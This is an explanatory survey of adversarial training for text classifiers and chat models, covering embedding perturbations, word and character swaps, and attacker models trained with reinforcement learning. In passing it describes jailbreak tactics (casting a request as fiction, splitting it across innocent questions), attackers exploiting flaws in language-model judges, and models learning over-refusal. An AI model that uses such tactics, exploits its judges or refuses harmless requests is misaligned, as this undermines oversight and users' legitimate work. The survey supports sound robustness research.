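# Generated attacks and small perturbations in adversarial training for text models

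## Small changes and whole new texts: the two kinds of attack

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model more robust by training it on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make it fail. The person or program that builds these inputs is the attacker, and the model under attack is the defender. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers. Later work on models that read and write text uses two quite different kinds of attack. One makes small changes to an existing text, and the other submits an entirely new text.

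*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". The classifier correctly labelled the line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films". Adversarial training adds the altered line to the training data with the label "negative" and continues training until the classifier labels it correctly.

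For a chat model, an adversarial example is a prompt that gets the model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware. This is known as a jailbreak. The attacker doesn't have to start from an existing prompt or stay close to one. They may present the request as a scene in a novel or spread it over several innocent-looking questions. Adversarial training pairs the successful prompt with a refusal.

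*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition of an adversarial example that covers both cases, namely an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Many researchers at the time used the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers rarely work under such a limit. A spammer, for example, writes a message from scratch and cares only that it delivers the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

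They also set out five levels of freedom for an attacker: changes nobody could notice, changes that keep the content, any input that looks genuine, any input that carries required content, and any input at all. According to *SoK* (2024), a later survey, research historically kept to the first two levels, the most restrictive, and has only recently moved on to the third and fourth.

### The worst case inside a limit

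For small changes, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that most later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training example, y for its correct label, and S for the set of allowed changes. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss the most for each example. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. In practice, a program alternates between the two, holding the weights fixed while it attacks a batch of examples and then taking an ordinary training step on the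 attacked versions.

Mądry and colleagues worked with images, and their S limited how much each pixel could change. Two choices of S are common for text. One limits how far an attack can shift the embeddings, the vectors of numbers a model uses to represent words, as in FreeLB. The other is a list of sentences that differ from the original in a few words, so x + δ means one of those sentences. An attack that stays within either limit is a perturbation-based attack.

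The formula is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If the loss is small even for the worst allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the guarantee requires the true worst case, and attack programs only approximate it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, and that later work had overturned the reported robustness of 18 defences.

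The formula also implicitly assumes that no change in S can alter the right answer, because it uses the same label y for x + δ as for x. This assumption is safe enough for a faint shift in pixel values, but it often fails for text.

### What counts as small in a text

"The film is good" and "The film is not good" differ by one word and have opposite labels. "I would happily sit through it again" shares no word with "The film is good" and has the same label. A limit on the number of edited words therefore allows some changes that reverse the meaning and excludes some rewrites that preserve it. Distance between embeddings is also an unreliable measure, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to lie close together, and opposites occur in similar contexts. Word-swapping attacks therefore often use embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart.

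Morris and colleagues concluded that text has no clear equivalent of an indistinguishable change. They proposed four requirements that an attacker might have to meet, depending on the situation: keep the meaning, keep the grammar, change few characters, and avoid looking tampered with. They also checked two well-known word-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, whose creators claimed that they preserved meaning. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's switch from positive to negative counted as a successful attack, though it seems a reasonable response to the new wording. Human raters scored how far they agreed that the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave TextFooler 3.28 on average and GeneticAttack 2.70.

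The researchers next tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until raters agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack success rate, the share of texts for which the program finds a working change, fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Most of the apparent weakness to the original attack came from edits that exceeded the intended limit.

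Larger checks found the same problem, with very different figures. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to standard language-understanding tasks and reported that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people sentiment texts from nine word-based attacks. The participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The gap between the studies is partly due to scoring. Wang and colleagues counted an example as valid only if at least four of five annotators chose the original label, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues counted individual answers to a two-way question, where guessing would score 50%.

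The attacks also differ widely in how often readers still give the altered text its original label. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants did so 55.4% of the time for texts from BAE and CLARE, barely better than guessing, and 87.5% of the time for texts from IGA, about as often as for untouched text. Automatic similarity scores do not reliably show which edits preserve meaning. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a shared task on fooling text classifiers, only 11% of the adversarial examples kept the original meaning when checked manually, far fewer than the automatic scores had suggested.

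Chat models have the same problem. A common limit lets the attacker append a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, note that 20 tokens are enough to change what the request means. For example, adding "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous" makes the whole request harmless. Yet they could prove one safety detector robust to only about two changed tokens on average. The limits that allow proofs are thus very tight, and looser ones can let the attacker change the correct label.

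### Dropping the limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that an attack start from an existing input. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input with a clear right answer that the model confidently gets wrong. The paper proposed a contest in which defenders submit a model that classifies images as birds or bicycles, and attackers may submit any image that unambiguously shows one or the other. An attack succeeds if all the human judges agree on the class and the model confidently gives the wrong one, and a single success breaks the defence. The model may abstain when unsure, but it must classify 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly, so it cannot win by abstaining on everything.

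Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put nearly the same idea into symbols, without the condition about confidence. Write f(x) for the model's answer and o(x) for the answer of an oracle, in practice a human, and let O be the set of inputs for which the oracle has an answer. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

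$$A_u = \{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

This set contains every perturbation-based adversarial example, so a defence that covered all of it would cover small changes too, but a defence against small changes need not cover the whole set. Song and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that came with a mathematical proof that no attack within a set pixel limit could succeed on more than 5.8% of the digits. They used an image generator to produce new digits that the classifier misread, and showed each one to five people. By majority vote, 88.8% of these images showed the digit the generator had been told to draw. They noted that this did not contradict the proof, which covered only limited changes to existing images.

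Later papers do not all use "unrestricted" in the same way. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for edits of a reference image with no limit on pixel changes, and excludes images made from scratch. The wider 2018 sense is more useful for describing attackers that write their own texts.

The training objective changes accordingly. Let π be the attacker, a model with weights φ that assigns a probability to every possible text, and let J be a judge, a person or program that supplies the correct answer:

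$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi_{\phi}}\big[L(\theta,\, x',\, J(x'))\big]$$

The attacker adjusts φ to write texts that raise the defender's loss, and the defender adjusts θ to lower its loss on those texts. The judge also discards texts that have no clear right answer. Unlike the perturbation objective, this objective has no original example x or allowed set S, and it uses J(x′) instead of the stored label y.

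Dropping the limit makes that replacement necessary. Under a perturbation limit, one person labels a review once and that label is reused for every variant, whether or not it still fits, but a newly generated text has no label to reuse. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this problem for images by telling their generator which digit to draw and using that instruction as the label. People who looked at the resulting images agreed with the instruction about 80% of the time, so a training set that relied on these labels could have had as many as one image in five labelled wrongly.

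Such errors are also not random. Dunn and colleagues trained a generator from the start to make images that were realistic and also fooled the classifier. They measured how each goal pulled on the generator and found that the two pulls came to point in nearly opposite directions. The same conflict exists in text. If an attacker has to write a positive review that the classifier labels negative, it is easy to do so by writing one that is not really positive.

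With a chat model, the judge must decide whether the prompt asks for something forbidden and whether the reply provides it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that researchers almost always leave the attacker's input unrestricted, since any input might draw out a harmful answer, and that success has become a matter of opinion. Many researchers use another language model as the judge. Such judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is harmless, and an attack can fool both the judge and the defender. A developer who used the same judge to filter the defender's replies would automatically get a perfect score, because the filter would block every reply the judge counts as a successful attack.

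Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that jailbreaks are in one respect a simpler problem because the model only has to withhold one kind of behaviour, whatever the context, while a classifier must get every class right. That helps only once somebody has established that the request is harmful. Suppose an attacker rewrites a request for malware until it asks how virus scanners recognise malware. The request is now harmless, and the chat model is right to answer it. If the judge still labels it harmful and the prompt goes into the training data with a refusal attached, the model learns to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

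Even with perfect judges, training against an unlimited attacker may never end. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker whose method ignores the defender's weights produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can collect and learn. Dunn and colleagues, however, tested an attacker that adapts. In each round of one experiment, they added 80,000 generated digits to the training set, trained the classifier to almost 100% accuracy, then let the generator adapt again. After 30 rounds, the generator could still adapt until more than 80% of its images fooled the classifier. This 2019 result is for small images of digits, and chat models may behave differently, but it shows why training on one batch of attacks may not be enough.

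### What the attacker may write, and how it finds the attack

People often treat "unrestricted attack" and "attack by reinforcement learning" as the same thing. They answer separate questions. One is what the attacker may write, and the main possibilities run from tight to loose:

| What the attacker may write | What limits it | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the embeddings | The distance that the vectors may move | The original label |
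| Edits to single tokens | A number of edits or a similarity score | The original label, if the meaning survived |
| A rewrite of a seed text | The seed's intent | The seed, once a judge has checked the rewrite |
| A text from scratch | Only that the input be valid | A judge |

Attackers also differ in how they find an attack that works. An attacker can follow gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the loss, but this requires access to the defender's internals. It can also search by trying candidates and keeping those that do damage, or use reinforcement learning to learn from experience which kinds of text succeed. An attacker without a limit on what it produces does not have to use reinforcement learning, since Song and Dunn and their colleagues made images from scratch with gradients alone. An attacker that uses reinforcement learning may also be limited. Many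 are given a seed, such as a harmful request, and may only reword it, which puts them between small changes and whole new texts.

Morris and colleagues showed that comparing attacks can mislead when both the search method and the limits differ. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, and readers could easily credit its search method, which ranks the words of a text by importance and replaces them greedily. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which breeds better variants from earlier ones. Morris and colleagues ran both methods on the same classifier of film reviews under the same limits. The greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts and the genetic search on 95.0% with TextFooler's loose limits, and on 10.6% and 12.0% with strict limits. The genetic search was therefore better, though it needed over 40 times as many queries to the classifier, and TextFooler's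 advantage had come from its looser limits. Crediting training for the difference between trained attackers with no limit and word swappers under a tight one would risk the same mistake.

The search method matters more as the space grows. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five possible substitutes, every position has six options, counting the original word, and the sentence has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, variants. If the attacker may swap at most two words, only 1,176 remain, including the original. If the attacker can instead fill the ten positions freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible strings. At a thousand texts a second, a program would get through the 60 million variants in about 17 hours. The 10⁴⁷ strings would take about 10⁴⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

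Almost all of those strings are nonsense that no judge would accept. An attacker can find readable ones with a language model, which already puts most of its probability on fluent text. The attacker then has to shift that probability towards texts that make the defender fail.

### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

An image generator can learn directly from gradients, because an image is a grid of numbers and the gradients measure how a small change to each number affects the classifier's loss. Text is harder because it is a string of discrete choices, and a word like "film" can't be increased slightly. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this problem by using only scores to train the generator.

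The attacker starts as an ordinary language model with an instruction and perhaps a seed request to reword. It samples several texts, say four. The training program sends each one to the defender, and a judge scores the outcome, for example 1 if the text was valid and the defender failed, and 0 otherwise. If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful text is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the attacker's weights to make the successful text more probable and the other three less probable, in proportion to these differences. Because the model generates text token by token, the adjustment affects the probability of each token, which also makes texts similar to the successful one more likely. The attacker then samples again, and the process repeats without needing access to the defender's internals.

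Left to itself, this loop tends to go astray. The attacker may find strings that earn a high score through some flaw in the judge, or it may discover one trick that works and repeat it for ever, a narrowing known as mode collapse. A standard remedy is to charge the attacker for drifting from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi_{\phi}}\left[R(x') - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\phi}(x')}{\pi_{0}(x')}\right]$$

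R is the score, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the attacker is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain text, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, so a success that scores 1 counts as 0.7. A larger β keeps the texts fluent and varied, but it also keeps the attacker close to what the starting model would have written.

The scores also have to differ. If all four texts fail, their scores all equal the average and only the drift penalty changes the weights, so an attacker facing a strong defender may learn nothing for a long time. Designers can reduce this problem with graded scores, such as the probability a classifier gives to the wrong label or a judge's rating of how harmful a reply is. Graded scores let the attacker learn from partial progress, but they also give it more chances to exploit the judge. Developers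 have nonetheless used trained attackers, including GPT-Red, in making commercial models.

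## 2016–2021: training on small changes to words and embeddings

A program can find a small, damaging change to an image by following the gradient, but words are discrete. In its simplest form, each word is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 marking the word. Replacing a word means swapping one such list for another, and no list between the two represents a word.

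Neural text models first convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that a program can change slightly. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore perturbed the embeddings instead of the words. They knew of no earlier work that used adversarial training to improve a text model.

### One step along the gradient

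Their method takes a single step. The program computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and shifts the embeddings in that direction as far as the limit ε allows:

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Suppose a text has one word, its embedding has only two numbers, and the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so if the shift can have a length of at most 1, dividing the gradient by 5 gives the shift (0.6, 0.8). If the loss rose in a straight line, this shift would raise it by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the most any shift of length 1 could, while a shift at right angles to the gradient, such as (0.8, −0.6), would add nothing. The program adds (0.6, 0.8) to the embedding, keeps the original label, and takes a training step that lowers the combined loss on the original and shifted versions. A real text has many words, and the limit applies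 to all their embeddings jointly. The loss also curves, so one step only approximates the worst case.

Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial shifts. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and in such a space a small random shift is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss. On IMDB film reviews, Miyato and colleagues measured an error rate of 7.39% with ordinary training, 7.20% with random noise on the embeddings, and 6.21% with adversarial shifts. They also rescaled the embeddings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because a model could otherwise make any shift of fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings.

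A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels. It looks for the shift that changes the model's output the most, then trains the model to give the same output as before. The researchers could therefore add 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and the error fell to 5.91%. But the error rose from 17.9% to 19.1% on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets with fewer than 10,000 labelled training examples and almost 8 million unlabelled ones. A model can be perfectly stable without being accurate, for example by giving every text the same label. The researchers suspected that the unlabelled texts had outweighed the labelled ones, so that training favoured stability over accuracy.

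The training also changed the embeddings themselves. Before it, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", and after adversarial training it was the nineteenth.

All these error rates are for reviews that nobody had tampered with. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as regularisation, a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They said they did not intend it as a defence, because a shifted embedding corresponds to no real word and an attacker who types text presumably can't reach the embeddings.

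Each word embedding in the IMDB experiment had 256 numbers with a variance of 1, so two words picked at random from the training texts would typically be about 23 apart. A limit of 5 on the total shift across a review worked very well, but a shift that small generally couldn't turn even one word into another.

### Several smaller steps

A single step uses only the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient may change along the way. Mądry and colleagues had dealt with this on images by taking several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and scaling the shift back whenever it exceeded the limit. With a limit of 1, for example, a shift of (1.2, 1.6) has length 2 and is scaled back to (0.6, 0.8). Every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, which takes a lot of computation with a large language model.

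*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses the weight gradient from every step, while the usual multi-step method uses only the one from the final shift. A backward run that produces the gradient for the embeddings can also produce the gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB starts from a small random shift and, at each of K steps, adds the weight gradient to a running average before moving the shift further. After the last step, it updates the weights once, using the average. The model thus trains on K shifted copies of each text, at different distances from the original, instead of on one. The "free" in the name refers to the weight gradients, since the K runs are still needed.

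Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They applied it to two pre-trained language models, BERT-base and the larger RoBERTa-large, but only during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. BERT-base's overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4, although its score for recognising paraphrases fell slightly. RoBERTa-large's overall score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with both figures coming from ensembles that combine several models per task. These scores measure general language skill on ordinary test questions, not resistance to attack.

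The researchers tested robustness only to further shifts of the embeddings. They ran a 2,000-step search around each test example for the largest rise in loss. Compared with ordinary training, FreeLB cut the median rise by about 41%, 65% and 77% on three GLUE tasks. They justified leaving out attacks that edit text by arguing that an attacker on embeddings is strictly stronger, because it can make changes that no wording could produce. That would hold if the limit on shifts were wide enough to include the swaps a text attacker might make. Under a tight limit, the embedding attacker can reach points that no text occupies but can't reach most real word swaps, so neither attacker can make all the changes the other can.

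### Penalising changes in the output

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on the original text and added a penalty for instability:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the model's output, a probability for each label, D measures how far two outputs differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The correct label y appears only in the first term. Suppose the model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive, and the worst shift lowers this to 60%. The predicted label is still right, but D is about 0.54, compared with about 0.004 if the worst shift had lowered the probability only to 88%. The idea comes from virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) developed in *Virtual Adversarial Training* as a general method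 for learning from labelled and unlabelled data.

SMART also discourages weight updates that would sharply change the model's outputs from one step to the next. This component involves no attack. On RTE, a GLUE task with only 2,500 training examples, BERT-base scored 63.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71.2% with SMART. When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty but kept the restraint on updates, the model still scored 70.8%. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, where the score rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with all of SMART but only to 84.8% without the penalty. On the small dataset, the restraint on updates could therefore account for nearly all of an improvement that readers might attribute to adversarial training.

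Jiang and colleagues also used ANLI, a collection of reasoning questions that people wrote to make models answer incorrectly. RoBERTa-large answered 53.7% correctly after ordinary training and 57.1% with SMART. Both versions had trained on other ANLI questions, so this style of attack was already in their training data. Accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3% on the last of the collection's three rounds but fell from 73.8% to 72.4% on the first.

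Later variants changed how the shifts were distributed across words. Li and Qiu (2021) objected that FreeLB starts every text from fresh random noise and sets one limit for the whole text, though some words matter far more than others. Their method, *TAVAT*, stores the last shift it found for each word, starts from there when the word appears again, and allows larger shifts on words with larger gradients. They reported a GLUE score of 80.9 for BERT-base, compared with the same baseline of 78.3.

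Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, changed the direction in which embeddings are shifted during training. BERT makes some errors on MNLI more often than others, and "neutral" is a particularly common wrong answer. Their program counts these errors, picks a wrong label in proportion to how often the model makes that mistake, and shifts the embeddings towards it. They then tested a model trained on MNLI on HANS, where shortcuts that such models tend to use lead to wrong answers. Accuracy was 55.4% with ordinary training, 62.0% with FreeLB, 62.5% with a SMART-style penalty and 65.8% with targeted shifts. On MedNLI, which uses medical text, accuracy rose from 43.2% with ordinary training to 60.6% with targeted shifts. These are sizeable gains on unfamiliar questions, and better evidence of wider benefits than a GLUE score.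 But both test sets were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for questions that the newly trained models would get wrong.

### Swapping real characters and words

Other researchers kept the attack in the text and used gradients to choose the edits. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, returned to the one-hot list. Swapping character a for character b changes the 1 at a's position to a 0 and the 0 at b's position to a 1, so the gradient gives an estimate of the effect on the loss:

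$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

If the gradient is 0.2 at the current character and 1.5 at a possible replacement, the estimated rise is 1.3. One forward and backward pass through the model gives these numbers for every position and replacement. Trying each swap separately in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 forward passes. The estimate is rough because the gradient describes only tiny changes and a swap is a larger one, but it's good enough to rank the candidates. To combine several swaps, the program makes one, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping a handful of the most promising versions at each step.

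A news classifier correctly labeled a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday "World" with 57% confidence. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labeled it "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Such typos affected human readers much less. In a survey with 600 articles, the median participant's accuracy was 87.49% on clean articles and 85.71% on altered ones.

For adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed 20% of the characters in each training text, choosing all the swaps from one backward pass to save time. They then attacked the trained classifiers with the slower and stronger search. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of texts after ordinary training, and adding random character swaps to the training data barely helped, lowering the rate to 95.63%. The rate was 87.43% after training on embedding shifts, adapted from the 2016 method of Miyato and colleagues, and 69.32%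 after training on HotFlip's own swaps. Training on HotFlip's swaps also gave the lowest error on unaltered articles, 7.65% compared with 8.27% for ordinary training.

Training on embedding shifts therefore gave some protection against real edits, but much less than training on real edits did. The comparison favours HotFlip because the test attack made the same kind of change as HotFlip's training, only with a better search. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledged that an attack that works on more than two texts in three is still a serious problem.

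Swapping whole words was harder, because a new word is more likely than a typo to change the meaning. So Ebrahimi and colleagues required a replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 successful attacks with one or two swaps on a sentiment classifier, about 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The researchers did not repeat the training experiment with word swaps.

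### A comparison on sentiment analysis

By 2021, embedding training had a good record on ordinary accuracy but had seldom been tested directly against edited text. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) did much of the missing testing in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, the short snippets of MR and the much longer reviews of IMDB, using ordinary training and seven alternatives.

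Two of the alternatives only added new versions of the training texts, without attacking the model. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, while SSMBA masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps. Three others trained the model on word-swapping attacks generated during training. The last two shifted the embeddings, one to raise the loss on the correct label, as FreeLB does, and the other to change the model's output, as SMART does. Both were basic versions, and the researchers expected refined ones to do better.

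They then attacked every model with four word-swapping programs: TextFooler, BAE, A2T and PSO. The table gives the attack success rate, as a share of texts averaged over the four programs, along with accuracy on unaltered reviews and fine-tuning time.

| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 93.49% | 79 |
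| Added texts: SSMBA | 60.3% | 61.0% | 85.24% | 93.49% | 113 |
| Added texts: back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 93.44% | 211 |
| Word swaps: A2T | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.58% | 92.59% | 1,601 |
| Word swaps: A2T with a language model | 57.2% | 49.2% | 83.90% | 92.70% | 1,494 |
| Word swaps: BERT-Attack | 56.1% | 52.6% | 84.61% | 92.63% | 1,495 |
| Embedding shifts: correct label | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 93.80% | 158 |
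| Embedding shifts: stable output | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.49% | 93.24% | 163 |

Embedding shifts gave the best accuracy on both datasets and needed about twice the computation of ordinary training. They barely improved robustness on MR, and on IMDB they made the attacks more successful than against ordinary BERT. Training on word swaps made attacks less successful but lowered accuracy somewhat, and on IMDB it took about 19 times as long as ordinary training. Altinisik and colleagues concluded that training on edited text gives the best robustness. In their own IMDB results, however, back-translation did better, though it involves no attack, and it barely reduced accuracy. They thought it did well there because long reviews are easier to paraphrase in varied ways.

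The averages hide large differences between attacks. Training on embedding shifts with the correct label reduced A2T's success on IMDB from 59.5% to 43.0%, but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%, possibly because A2T uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose which word to replace, and embedding training flattens the loss in those directions. TextFooler instead removes words one at a time to find which matters most. Training on A2T's own swaps also lowered A2T's success on IMDB, to 51.1%, and raised TextFooler's, to 86.5%. A defence against one word-swapping attack could therefore leave a model more vulnerable to another, even though both attacks made small edits to the same reviews.

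Some of these "successes" were probably not errors, given what Morris and colleagues had found about TextFooler's edits. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing ways of training than for estimating how often a model would fail. Even the comparisons could be misleading if one kind of training makes a model more sensitive to real changes in meaning. The study also covers only one task and one fairly small model.

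### Inputs far from any training example

Each of these methods starts from a training example and stays near it. FreeLB and SMART control what the model does within a small distance of reviews it has already seen, and HotFlip covers versions of those reviews with some characters changed. The training doesn't directly constrain the model's answer to a review written from scratch, such as one that praises a film in words normally used to complain. In images, Song and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was proven robust to small changes, and it still misread newly generated digits. For text, the closest tests in these papers are ANLI and HANS. The results on them are encouraging, but an attacker who writes new texts against the finished model could try any kind of text. None of the papers tested such an attacker, so they leave open whether training on small changes would help against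 one.

Miyato and colleagues proposed embedding shifts to improve a classifier's ordinary accuracy, and the shifts remain useful for that, especially when labelled examples are scarce. From 2024, researchers also adapted them to chat models, explicitly as a defence against jailbreaks.

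## 2018–2024: training a model to write the attacks

HotFlip and TextFooler start a new search for every text they attack. A trained attacker does most of its computation during training and can then write an attack in a fraction of a second. It can also change a sentence's length and structure, which a program that only swaps words can't do.

Early attack-writing models were hard to train. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, mention one from 2017 that repeated the same patterns, drifted from the original meaning and exploited flaws in the scoring. Later designers spent much of their effort on the same problems.

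### Writing reviews from scratch

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, built an attacker that writes whole film reviews without using reinforcement learning. It is a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses a review into a short list of numbers and a decoder network learns to rebuild the review from that list. Training also pushes these lists towards a standard bell-curve distribution. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers drawn from that distribution into new reviews, without the encoder. The decoder is also told whether to write a positive or a negative review, and this instruction serves as the label.

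A plain VAE makes a poor attacker. Only 10.3% of its Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 20.1% of its IMDB reviews fooled the classifier. Ren and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{VAE}} + \phi L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{disc}}$$

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds real reviews and how closely the lists follow the bell curve. The second falls as the classifier assigns more probability to the wrong label, and φ sets its weight. The third comes from discriminators, networks trained to distinguish generated reviews from real ones of the same class, while the generator is trained to produce reviews that they classify as real.

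The adversarial term needs a gradient from the classifier, so during training the decoder outputs a weighted average of word embeddings, such as 90% "dull" and 10% "slow", instead of a single word. This average changes smoothly, so the gradient can flow back to the decoder. The attacker needs access to the classifier's internals only during training. Training took about one hour on Rotten Tomatoes and three on IMDB, and each attack then took 0.014 seconds.

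The discriminators were essential for generating valid attacks. When the researchers checked samples of 100 Rotten Tomatoes reviews by hand, they accepted 75% as valid attacks with the discriminators and 15% without them. On IMDB the figures were 73% and 12%. Without the discriminators, the easiest way to get a "positive" review labelled negative was to put a word such as "bad" in it. The generated Rotten Tomatoes reviews fooled the classifier slightly more often without the discriminators, 94.1% of the time compared with 90.2%. Dunn and colleagues had found the same conflict between realism and deception in generated images.

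Ren and colleagues then added 4,000 generated reviews to the Rotten Tomatoes training data and 8,000 to IMDB's. Accuracy on other generated reviews rose from 0 to over 90%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed about the same. This is a weak test, because the new reviews came from the same generator, which had not been adapted to the retrained classifier. About a quarter of the checked reviews were also invalid, so some of the labels were wrong. Since the classifier still gave over 90% of the generated reviews their intended label, it had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise the generator's style.

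They also compared this from-scratch method with pair-wise generation, in which the same model rewrites existing reviews one at a time. The Rotten Tomatoes training set has only about 8,000 reviews, so to get a larger number of successful attacks by rewriting them, the researchers had to raise φ, which made the writing less fluent. From scratch, they could keep φ very small and draw more samples. With equal numbers of training attacks, the two methods led to similar accuracy on adversarial reviews, but the reviews written from scratch were more fluent. The researchers tested each method on held-out attacks from its own output, so the results don't show whether training on whole new reviews protects a classifier against rewrites, or the reverse.

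### Rewriting for a reward

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker without access to the classifier's internals. The attacker could submit any text and receive the classifier's output probabilities, which were enough to train it.

They started from an encoder-decoder, a network that reads one text and writes another. This one worked both word by word and letter by letter. They first trained it to vary a text, but not yet to fool a model, using 5 million pairs of paraphrases with random typos added. After this training, it could turn "movie was good" into "film is gud".

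The reward then combined three scores. The first was one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, with a weight of 1. The second came from a network that estimates whether two texts have the same meaning, with a weight of 0.5. The third measured how similar the spelling was, with a weight of 0.25. For each text, the program sampled one rewrite and also generated the attacker's most likely rewrite, whose reward served as the baseline in place of an average. If the sample earned 1.2 and the most likely rewrite 0.9, the difference of 0.3 made the sample more probable in future.

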